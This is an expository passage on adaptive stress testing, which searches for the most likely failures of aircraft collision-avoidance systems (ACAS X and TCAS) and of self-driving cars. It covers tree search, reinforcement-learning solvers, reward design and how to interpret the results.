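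Suppose seeds 17, 402 and 9 lead to a moment when one aircraft has just started to climb. To return to that moment, the search resets the simulator and supplies the same seeds in the same order. It doesn't need a record of the aircraft's altitude or the collision-avoidance software's stored data, because the list of seeds determines the whole situation. This works only if all randomness in the simulator comes from the seeds. A component that reads the computer's clock, for example, would make the replay go differently. A tester can also run two collision-avoidance systems on the same seeds and look for encounters in which only one fails.

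If the search picked every seed at random, it would be doing direct Monte Carlo, since random seeds produce disturbances at their natural frequencies. It improves on this by keeping promising beginnings and trying many continuations of each. The drawback is that nearby seeds don't produce similar disturbances. Seed 17 may produce a gentle climb and seed 18 a steep turn, so the search can't make a climb slightly steeper by changing the seed slightly and can only draw another seed.

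### One iteration of tree search

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and the root is the empty list, which represents the start of the encounter. Each iteration runs the simulator once from start to finish and has four stages.

**Selection.** At a node $s$ that is already in the tree, the search picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

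$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average reward from node $s$ onward in the runs that used seed $x$ there. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search chose seed $x$ there. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials, scaled by $c$, which is 100 in the aircraft tests. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 40 with a seed that averages −900 and 5 with a seed that averages −950. The bonuses are 34 and 96, so the seeds score −866 and −854, and the search chooses the second seed although its average is worse.

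**Progressive widening.** If the search drew a new seed on every visit, it would never try any seed twice, because there are so many possible seeds, and its averages would be meaningless. So it adds a new seed only when the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ seeds. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty above.) With the published values, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 10 visits can have four seeds, and a root with 2,000 visits can have about 320.

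**Rollout.** When the chosen seeds lead to a list that isn't yet in the tree, the search adds it as a new node. It then finishes the run with random seeds, up to 50 steps.

**Update.** The search adds up the rewards of the run and uses the total to update the average of each seed it selected within the tree. If the second seed in the example now leads to a total of −600, its average rises from −950 over five trials to about −892 over six. On the next visit its score is about −804, so the search selects that seed again unless it draws a new one instead.

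The algorithm also keeps a separate record of the best complete run so far, because that run will usually have ended in a random rollout, which the tree doesn't store. The tree's averages can also be misleading, since a seed that leads to one likely failure and forty wide misses has a bad average. Tree search converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but the two-aircraft tests used 2,000. A plot in the 2015 paper shows that the search concentrated its visits, producing a tree that is broad near the root and deep in a few places. If the runs had been spread evenly over the 320 first seeds, each seed would have had about six, and the later part of each run would have been almost entirely random.

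### The limits of path likelihood

Koren and colleagues give two reasons to look for the most likely failure. It points engineers to a weakness they can repair, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies only to single paths, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. In the earlier example of a billion pedestrians, the most likely single failure, the parked van, caused only 1% of the collisions.

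The bound also assumes that the search has found the best path, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum. The most likely failure is at least as likely as any failing path the search finds, but the search may have missed a more likely one.

The most likely path can also look very different from a typical one. Suppose a tester varies six quantities over 50 time steps, 300 numbers in all, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero. In the most likely run, all 300 are zero, so the pedestrian walks steadily and the sensors make no errors. In a typical run, the squares of the numbers, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 300, and the probability density is lower than that of the all-zero run by a factor of about $e^{150}$, or $10^{65}$. Yet almost every real run is of the typical sort, because there are so many more ways for the numbers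 to deviate slightly than for all of them to be zero. AST therefore tends to find failures in which the only disturbances are the few that cause the failure. This makes the cause easy to see, but the path is a poor guide to what a real accident would look like.

Continuous quantities, such as acceleration, cause another difficulty. Any exact value has probability zero, so AST uses the *probability density*, the probability per unit of the quantity, and this density depends on the unit. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. An ordinary step with acceleration close to zero has a density of about 4, so its logarithm adds 1.4 to the reward. If acceleration is measured in centimetres per second squared, the same step has a density of about 0.04, and its logarithm subtracts 3.2.

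This would shift every score equally if all runs had the same length, but a run stops when a failure occurs. Suppose two failures are made of ordinary steps, one lasting 20 steps and the other 30. In metres they score about 28 and 42, so the longer one ranks as more likely. In centimetres they score about −64 and −97, so the shorter one ranks as more likely. The choice of unit also affects how large the bonus $R_E$ must be, because in metres a harmless walk of 50 steps scores about 69 points, which the bonus has to outweigh.

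Lee and colleagues use the density only as a relative measure of likelihood. It is $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of their two-aircraft encounters and $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for one with three aircraft, but this does not mean the second is a hundred billion times as likely. The encounters differ in length and in the number of pilots whose commands enter the product, and neither density includes the probability of the starting positions. Those positions are fixed before the search begins, so "most likely" means most likely from that start. Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft in one of the failures they found would have reached their starting positions.

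Errors in the disturbance model can also make the wrong failure appear the most likely. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, and a pilot who has had the warning is less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards the other aircraft. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator left out the effect of these warnings and so overestimated the probability of sudden manoeuvres.

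More recent methods give up the search for a single best path. They aim at the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the paths that fail. In symbols, with $\tau$ for a path,

$$p(\tau \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}}{P(\text{failure})}$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A method that drew samples from this distribution for the billion pedestrians would return a low-sun collision 99 times in 100. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* points out that nobody can calculate the distribution exactly for a complex system, so methods have to approximate it. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats the task as Bayesian inference, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical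 Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce failing paths.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

The AST reward stays the same whichever algorithm maximises it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. At each step, the network outputs the average and spread of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the disturbance. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the network so that disturbances from high-scoring runs become more likely. Unlike a search over seeds, this method can make a disturbance slightly larger or smaller.

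They compared the two on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. They measured effort in simulator steps and ran tree search 100 times per scenario.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps to first collision, one run | Deep RL: steps | Tree search: reward | Same, sensor noise removed | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
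| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the lane | 4,910,000 | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the lane | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16,100,000 | 1,000,000 | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a higher-scoring collision than tree search every time, but the claim that it is faster is weaker. The paper reports that it needed less than 1% of the steps, but it multiplies the tree-search averages by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, as in the table above, tree search took about 6 and 16 times as many steps per run as deep reinforcement learning in the first and last scenarios, and about a fortieth as many in the second. Even with the multiplication, deep reinforcement learning used 43% of the steps in the second scenario. The two step counts are also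 not directly comparable, because the tree-search count stops at the first collision while the network goes on to improve the collisions it finds.

Much of the gap in reward comes from sensor noise. Tree search can only draw random seeds, so a little noise remains at every step and the penalties add up. The network learns to set the noise close to zero. Its path is better by the AST objective, although real sensors produce the kind of noise it removes. Tree search also had trouble with two pedestrians because one seed set the movements of both, so it couldn't keep a good path for one while improving the other's.

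In this study, Koren and colleagues also replaced $\log p$ in the reward with $-\log(1 + M)$, where $M$ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance of a disturbance from the average in units of its normal spread. This removes the problem of units, but the reward no longer ranks paths by likelihood. For example, if two paths have the same length, path P might have one disturbance at distance 3 and path Q four at distance 1, with all other steps exactly average. If the disturbances are Gaussian, Q is more likely, because its squared distances sum to 4 and P's sum to 9. But P gets the higher reward, $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$, compared with $-4\log 2 \approx -2.77$ for Q.

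| Penalty | Path P | Path Q | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\log(1+M)$ | 1.4 | 2.8 | P |
| Sum of $M$ | 3 | 4 | P |
| Sum of $M^2/2$, which follows the normal density | 4.5 | 2 | Q |

Q is about twelve times as likely as P, but the first two penalties are both smaller for P. They penalise one large disturbance less than several small ones, so the best path by either of them may not be the most likely failure, even under the study's own model of pedestrians. The third penalty would also have no units, and it would rank paths of equal length correctly.

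The first neural-network solver also had to read the simulator's state, which was the position of each pedestrian relative to the car. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed this need with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The network receives only its own previous disturbance, and that history is enough because the simulator is deterministic given the disturbances. Out of 32 starting arrangements of car and pedestrian, the recurrent network found a collision in 30 and tree search found one in 21. The best collision had a total distance of 125.5 for the network and 145.8 for tree search, where lower is better.

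Training one network per start quickly becomes impractical, because two values for each of the five starting quantities give 32 combinations and three give 243. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore trained a single network on random starts, with the start as an extra input. From the original 32 starts it found 25 collisions, fewer than the separate networks, but its best one had a total distance of 98.9. When they also ran it from other starts near the original ones, it found a collision for every one of the 32, and the best total distance fell to 91.7.

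All these results relied on a miss distance. Without one, the reward can steer the search away from failures, because a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances and the log-probability term penalises those. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested this at the same crossing and added *go-explore*, an algorithm that had set records on video games with rare rewards. It keeps a pool of moments it has reached, picks one (favouring those with high estimated value or few visits), replays the disturbances that led there, and explores at random from that point. Each solver had 100 iterations.

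| Scenario | Tree search | Deep RL | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| With miss distance, 50 steps | Found a failure | Found the likeliest failure | Found a failure |
| Without miss distance, 50 steps | Found the likeliest failure | Found none | Found a failure |
| Without miss distance, 100 steps | Found none | Found none | Found a failure |

Deep reinforcement learning went from best to useless, but the miss distance was not the only thing that changed. In the first scenario the pedestrian also started closer to the lane, so average behaviour led to a collision, and this must account for some of the difference between the first two rows. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both cover the same five seconds of walking and differ only in the length of a time step. Tree search failed when the same walk was divided into twice as many decisions.

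Koren and Kochenderfer also used the solvers in sequence, taking a failure found by one solver and training a neural network on it with the *backward algorithm*. This algorithm first trains the network from the last step of the failing path, then moves the starting point back one step at a time. The extra training raised the likelihood of every failure they gave it. In the first scenario, where the best possible reward was 0, it brought the rewards of the paths from tree search and deep reinforcement learning very close to 0. This stage used batches ten times as large as the original search over the same number of iterations, so part of the improvement may be due to the additional simulation.

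## What stress testing found in an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it, and reported the failures to the system's designers. ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have carried since the 1990s.

### TCAS and ACAS X

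The United States made TCAS compulsory on large aircraft after two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a last layer of protection that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from the delay of the reply. If another aircraft comes close, the pilot first gets a traffic alert. If a collision looks possible within about 20 to 40 seconds, the pilot gets a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". The system can strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. TCAS and the version of ACAS X that Lee and colleagues tested give only vertical advisories.

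TCAS chooses its advisories by rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates the outcome if the pilot began a standard climb or descent after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

ACAS X looks up its advisories in a large table. Its designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that adaptive stress testing uses for its search. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision and calculated the expected penalty for every advisory in every situation. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Because advisories are penalized, ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary ones than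 TCAS, but its advisories often come later.

When both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, the systems must not send both pilots the same way. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots obey. Stress testing looks for encounters that remain dangerous despite TCAS.

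### The simulated encounters

Lee and colleagues tested the compiled ACAS X program with the seed-based tree search described earlier. They drew the starting positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft from a statistical model of American air traffic built from radar recordings, favouring starts likely to lead to an NMAC. According to Katz and colleagues, models of this generation were based on nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States.

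The simulated sensors made no errors, and the pilots always obeyed advisories, starting five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any change to it. The search therefore controlled only what the pilots chose to do themselves. It could vary their climbs, descents, turns and airspeed until they began to obey, and only their turns and airspeed after that.

For encounters with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues spaced them evenly around a circle, all flying towards its centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. They ran 2,000 simulations for each starting configuration with two aircraft and 1,000 for each with three.

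### Failures with two aircraft

The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 starts with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 starts with three. It may have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft starts. Lee and colleagues aimed all three aircraft at a single point, so the two rates don't show how much more dangerous three aircraft are than two. In a separate comparison on 100 two-aircraft starts, tree search found more NMACs as its computing time grew, while direct Monte Carlo found none in the same time on the same laptop.

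They sorted the NMACs into groups by hand and judged how plausible each group was in real flying.

| Group | What happens | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing during the delay | The aircraft swap altitudes after the advisory but before the pilot obeys it | Depends on unlucky timing |
| Fast turns and fast climbs or descents | A sharp turn shortens the time left while one aircraft is also changing altitude quickly | Very unlikely in combination |
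| Manoeuvring against the advisory | The pilot does the opposite for five seconds and then obeys | Very rare, and ACAS X copes with most cases |
| Sudden manoeuvre | Two level aircraft are about to pass when one accelerates vertically towards the other | Extremely rare |

The first group shows why the pilot's delay matters. In one encounter, ACAS X advised aircraft 1 to climb while it was above aircraft 2. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so aircraft 1 started its climb from below aircraft 2. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred at 36 seconds. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available. Lee and colleagues found that most of the NMACs had several causes, so the groups overlap.

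ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier whenever two aircraft are due to pass at a safe but modest distance. But it would then issue many more advisories in encounters where neither aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, and pilots who get too many advisories may stop trusting them. The designers therefore have to weigh how often each kind of encounter occurs.

### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

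The most important failure involved the coordination messages. In several of the three-aircraft near mid-air collisions, all three pilots received and obeyed the same advisory. They held the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation as they converged horizontally.

The messages determine which aircraft goes up and which goes down in each pair, and three aircraft form three pairs. Suppose the system decides that A should pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each aircraft is then told to pass above one neighbour and below the other, which is contradictory. In an ordinary three-aircraft encounter, only one aircraft gets contradictory messages, and it stays level while the other two climb or descend around it. Here all three get contradictory messages, so all three stay level.

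In each of the three pairs, one aircraft must climb and the other descend. Only two of the eight possible combinations form a circle, in which every aircraft is told both to climb and to descend. If the higher aircraft in each pair always climbed, no circle could form, because the highest of the three would only be told to climb and the lowest only to descend. A circle therefore requires at least one pair to swap altitudes, which helps to explain why the case is so rare.

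When Lee and colleagues reported this to the ACAS X developers, they learned that the developers of both TCAS and ACAS X already knew about the issue and were working on it. The search had therefore found a real fault in the design without access to the program's logic. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it finds faults experts would miss, since the experts already knew about this one.

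Other three-aircraft NMACs may have no solution. In one, the middle aircraft had to avoid one aircraft below it and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues could not say whether any advisory would have worked.

### Searching for failures of only one system

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X needs to know where ACAS X would be worse. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues therefore ran two simulators side by side, one with aircraft carrying ACAS X and the other with aircraft carrying TCAS. The search gave both simulators the same seeds, so the simulated pilots behaved identically in both until the two systems gave different advice.

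The reward favours runs in which only ACAS X fails. With $R_E$ again the bonus for a failure, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the miss distances in the two simulators, a run scores as follows at its end:

| | NMAC | No NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X (under test) | $+R_E$ | $-d_1$ |
| TCAS (baseline) | $-R_E$ | $+d_2$ |

The score also includes the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators. If both systems fail, the two bonuses cancel. $R_E$ again has to be large enough that a run where only ACAS X fails scores higher than a run where neither system does. Leaving the log-probabilities aside, a run in which the aircraft miss each other by 300 feet with ACAS X and by 1,100 feet with TCAS scores 800. A run in which they have an NMAC with ACAS X and miss by 600 feet with TCAS scores $R_E + 600$, so the second run scores higher only if $R_E$ is above 200.

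Even with shared seeds, pilot commands can differ between the two simulations once the aircraft's positions differ. Part of a difference in outcome can therefore come from the pilots and not from the advice.

The researchers also added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an advisory. The ACAS X team already knew that this could cause an NMAC and wanted the search to find other failures.

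The stress test covered 2,700 starting conditions, with 3,000 runs for each, and saved the ten best runs from each search. Each search took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor-hours, or about eleven months on a single processor. With ACAS X in use, 28 of the 27,000 saved runs contained a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and these came from only 10 of the starting conditions.

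The clearest pattern in the three examples is that ACAS X alerted late. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 feet per minute. ACAS X told it to level off too late for it to do so, whereas TCAS avoided the near mid-air collision (NMAC) by issuing its advisories earlier. In another, the aircraft first flew apart, then curved back towards each other, and ACAS X issued its advisories only nine seconds before the NMAC. TCAS again acted earlier. In the third, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so. It then issued a stronger advisory in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together.

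Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X does not. With the same budget, they found 39 NMACs from 22 starts. In one, TCAS told the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed both advisories just before they crossed. Because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed before turning back towards each other. In another, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each response came too late for the situation that had prompted it. ACAS X resolved this encounter by issuing its crossing advisories slightly earlier and keeping them. Lee and colleagues suspect that better tracking helped. Both systems have to estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports rounded to 25 feet, and ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

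The researchers judged all the ACAS X failures to be rare in real operations, but the probability densities were a poor guide to how rare they were. The encounter with the fast climb had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, far higher than in the other examples described, yet the researchers called its combination of turning and climbing very rare. The density leaves out the starting conditions, which may already have been unusual.

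### Why these counts are not failure rates

To validate the system, the FAA also directly simulated very large numbers of encounters. Lee and colleagues quote the results for three sets, and the table lists them beside those from the differential search. All the results are for the same version of ACAS X.

| | ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC probability, 5,956,128 encounters | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ |
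| NMAC probability, 75,173,906 encounters | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ |
| NMAC probability, 100,000 encounters | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 4.106 × 10⁻² |
| NMACs found by differential search | 28 | 39 |
| Starts from which they came | 10 | 22 |

All five rows favour ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues call the agreement reassuring. But the search counts don't measure how much safer it is. Dividing 28 by the 27,000 runs they kept gives about 1 in 1,000. This is not the probability of any event in real flying, because the search selected those runs for their high scores. The number would also change with twice the simulations, a different penalty or a different number of runs kept per start. An NMAC that needs an absurd sequence of manoeuvres counts the same as one that needs an ordinary turn. Several of the 28 may be small variations on a single encounter, since one search can return ten similar runs.

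Counting starts avoids that last problem, but the comparison then rests on only 32 starts. If a start were equally likely to produce a failure for either system, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. The random simulations provide much stronger evidence. In the first set, the probabilities correspond to about 1,040 NMACs with ACAS X and 1,300 with TCAS, a difference of roughly five standard deviations if every encounter is weighted equally.

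The two methods also look at different parts of the problem. If $P_X$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities of an NMAC with each system, encounters in which both fail cancel out of the difference:

$$P_X - P_T = P(\text{only ACAS X fails}) - P(\text{only TCAS fails})$$

Random simulation can show that the right-hand side is negative. The differential search finds examples of each of the two terms, so a designer can see what got worse even though the total improved. ACAS X, for example, alerts later in fast climbs, but it alerted about half as many aircraft as TCAS (121,267 against 252,656) in a set of 293,101 encounters.

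The 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ rate also makes the failure of direct Monte Carlo on the 100 starts surprising. At that rate, 2,000 random runs from each start, as many as the tree search used in the main test, would produce about 35 NMACs. The most likely explanation is that the risk is very uneven: a few starts may make an NMAC quite likely and account for most of the total, and none of them may have been among the hundred. Another possible explanation is that the FAA's figures include things this simulator left out. If the first explanation is right, most of the 18 NMACs that the tree search found were very improbable failures from starts that are nearly always safe, and most of the risk came from starts outside the hundred.

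Europe has also tested ACAS X by random simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revised version with TCAS on simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to Lee and colleagues, the stress tests contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X, and in September 2018 RTCA, a US body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted the system as the replacement for TCAS.

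### Real pilots and imperfect sensors

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is less likely in a simulation with perfect sensors and fully compliant pilots than in real flight. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) measured the size of this effect. He used random simulation on sets of 50,000 artificial encounters, running each one 20 times with different sensor errors or pilot behaviour.

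Altimeters are the main source of sensor error. In these simulations, an altimeter's constant error at 12,000 feet has a standard deviation of about 54 feet. For the altitude difference between two aircraft, the standard deviation is about 76 feet, so in nearly one pair in five the error exceeds 100 feet, the vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In encounters where an aircraft changes its vertical speed, sensor errors raised the probability of an NMAC by about 70% for TCAS and 120% for ACAS X. ACAS X was still safer, but only by 11%. Based on these figures, its advantage with perfect sensors would have been about 31%.

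When the aircraft only turned, ACAS X did far better than TCAS. In Stroeve's simulations with sensor errors, about 1 in 20,000 of these encounters ended in an NMAC with ACAS X, compared with 1 in 500 with TCAS. Yet one of the three published examples in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't was an encounter with only turns, so an engineer who read that example alone might wrongly conclude that ACAS X handles turns worse than TCAS.

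Pilots' responses matter more than sensors. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 advisories to climb or descend near large American airports. Excluding aircraft on parallel approaches, pilots responded to about 62%. In European data, pilots had either not followed a first advisory or done the opposite eight seconds after it in 10% of cases. For advisories to climb or descend, the figure was 27%. In a survey, pilots reported not following about 11% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

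Conventional validation studies include pilots who ignore advisories in a simple way. If $R$ is the probability that a pilot responds, they compute

$$P_R = R\,P_{100\%} + (1-R)\,P_{0\%}$$

where $P_{100\%}$ is the NMAC probability when both pilots always respond and $P_{0\%}$ the probability when one of them never does. The formula leaves out the case in which both ignore their advisories. Suppose each pilot independently ignores one advisory in ten and never changes their mind. In an encounter that would end in an NMAC without any advice, both ignore it one time in a hundred, and then the NMAC is certain. That alone is five times the failure rate of TCAS on the turning encounters. Stroeve found that non-responding pilots contribute much more to the remaining risk than the difference between TCAS and ACAS X does. He also found that conventional estimates are often too low, and that the error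 is consistently larger for ACAS X.

In an earlier paper, *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) simulated two aircraft in level flight on crossing paths at the same altitude. With perfect sensors, TCAS always told the first aircraft to descend. With realistic sensor errors, TCAS told that aircraft to climb in about half of 10,000 runs. No NMAC occurred until the researchers gave pilots a 20% chance of ignoring each advisory. The NMAC probability then rose to 0.58% with TCAS and 1.14% with ACAS X, even though the average vertical separation was larger with ACAS X. The researchers caution against drawing general conclusions about the two systems from so few examples.

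Adaptive stress testing could include sensor errors and pilot responses, which are disturbances like any other, and Lee and colleagues mention adding them in future work. But the most likely failure would then often be one in which neither pilot obeys. If pilots ignore one advisory in ten, two ignored advisories lower the log-probability of a run by only $2\ln 10 \approx 4.6$, much less than a series of violent manoeuvres would. Such failures may well be the most realistic, but they give the designers of the advisory logic little to repair. To find other failures, the designers would probably need another penalty, like the one for pilots who accelerate against their advisories.

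### Flight-path prediction

Adaptive stress testing has since been used on other flight software. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied it to the part of a developmental flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path. Several of the researchers came from GE, which makes aircraft engines and electronics. The software takes a list of waypoints and the conditions along the route. A failure in this test is a problem with the prediction and does not involve a second aircraft.

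The reward had to change because this simulator gives a result only at the end of a run, when the software has its complete input. Moss and colleagues therefore recorded the steps of the search as it built the input and evaluated them together at the end. The search found more failures than the baseline methods did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. It was meant to catch problems that ordinary testing against written requirements would miss.

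## Searching for failures of self-driving cars

A street scene can vary in far more ways than an encounter between two aircraft, because it has pedestrians, parked vans and drivers who forget to cancel their indicators. Testers of self-driving cars therefore usually work on one *scenario* at a time, a short situation such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a left turn at a T-junction. They decide what may vary within it, how likely each variation is and what counts as a failure, then run a search and study the results.

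### A pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues followed each of these steps in a crosswalk study that compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. A car approaches a crossing on an otherwise empty two-lane road at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians walk towards the road. At every time step the search picks six numbers for each pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. With two pedestrians and 100 time steps, a run has 1,200 numbers.

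The disturbance model gives each number a normal distribution centred on zero, so the average pedestrian walks straight ahead at a constant speed and never reacts to the car. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic pedestrian model for later work.

The car uses a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the vehicle in front at a safe distance. The researchers made it treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front, so the car stops at the crossing. The car ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe but accepted it because they wanted to test the search, not build a good driver.

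Both algorithms found a collision in all three versions of the scenario, but only one version produced collisions that were useful to an engineer. When the pedestrian started 2 metres from the centre of the lane, the search had to steer them into the car. In the path found by tree search, the pedestrian almost stops and then turns sharply towards the car. The researchers blamed pedestrians for the collisions in this version and in the version with two pedestrians.

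When the pedestrian started 4 metres away, ordinary walking led to a collision. The car did not react until they were in the road, when it was too late to stop. In this case the researchers blamed the car and suggested that it should watch for people beyond the kerb. Because the pedestrian only had to walk normally, tree search needed far less simulation to find this collision than in the other two versions.

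### Several cars at a T-junction

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a car turning left at a T-junction while other cars drive along the main road. In each 0.18-second step, another car has a 97.6% chance of driving normally, a 1% chance of speeding up moderately and a 1% chance of slowing down moderately. Four other events have a 0.1% chance each: speeding up hard, slowing down hard, switching the indicator on or off, and changing its mind about turning. The researchers chose these probabilities themselves because they had no traffic data.

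Their method works backwards from collisions, much as the designers of ACAS X calculated its table of advisories. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ ends in a collision. It is 1 in a collision and 0 at a safe end. In any other state it is the average of $v$ over the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of the disturbances that lead there. The search then picks disturbance $x$, which leads to state $s'$, with probability

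$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}$$

Suppose another car has a 1% chance of speeding up, in which case the probability of a collision is 20%, and a 99% chance of driving normally, in which case it is 0.1%. Then $v(s)$ is about 0.003, and the search makes the car speed up two times in three instead of one time in a hundred. If $v$ were exact, every run would end in a collision and the runs would follow the failure distribution.

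The number of states limits this calculation. With 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and an indicator on or off, one car has 900 states. Two cars have 810,000, and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. So for five cars, Corso and colleagues solved four small problems, each with the tested car and one other, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. They also let only one car deviate at each step, which cut the possible combinations from 2,401 to 28 but ruled out failures in which two cars deviate at the same step.

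| How the disturbances are chosen | Two cars: runs with a collision | Log-probability | Five cars: runs with a collision | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts sampling towards earlier failures | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Working backwards | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

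The log-probabilities are evidently averages per time step, since seven equally likely disturbances average about −5.3. Treating all disturbances as equally likely produces more crashes, but only because the other drivers behave absurdly. With two cars, working backwards produced about 20 times as many collisions as direct Monte Carlo, and with five cars it produced about 200 times as many. The drivers in these collisions also behaved far more plausibly.

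The method is still approximate. Collisions found by direct Monte Carlo are true draws from the failure distribution, so a perfect method would match their −0.31. At the method's −0.66, a ten-step collision is about thirty times less likely than at −0.31. Some of that gap may come from the starting positions, because the method also produces collisions from positions where a collision is very unlikely.

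In one of the five-car collisions, a driver switches on the indicator but goes straight on, and the tested car pulls out too early. Human drivers sometimes leave their indicators on, so an engineer could act on this result, for example by making the tested car wait until the other car slows down.

### Scenario languages

A team that tests hundreds of scenarios needs a standard way to write them down. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail for describing a scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". An abstract scenario is the same description in a formal notation. A logical scenario gives ranges for quantities such as walking speed, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. A search for failures picks concrete scenarios from the ranges in a logical scenario.

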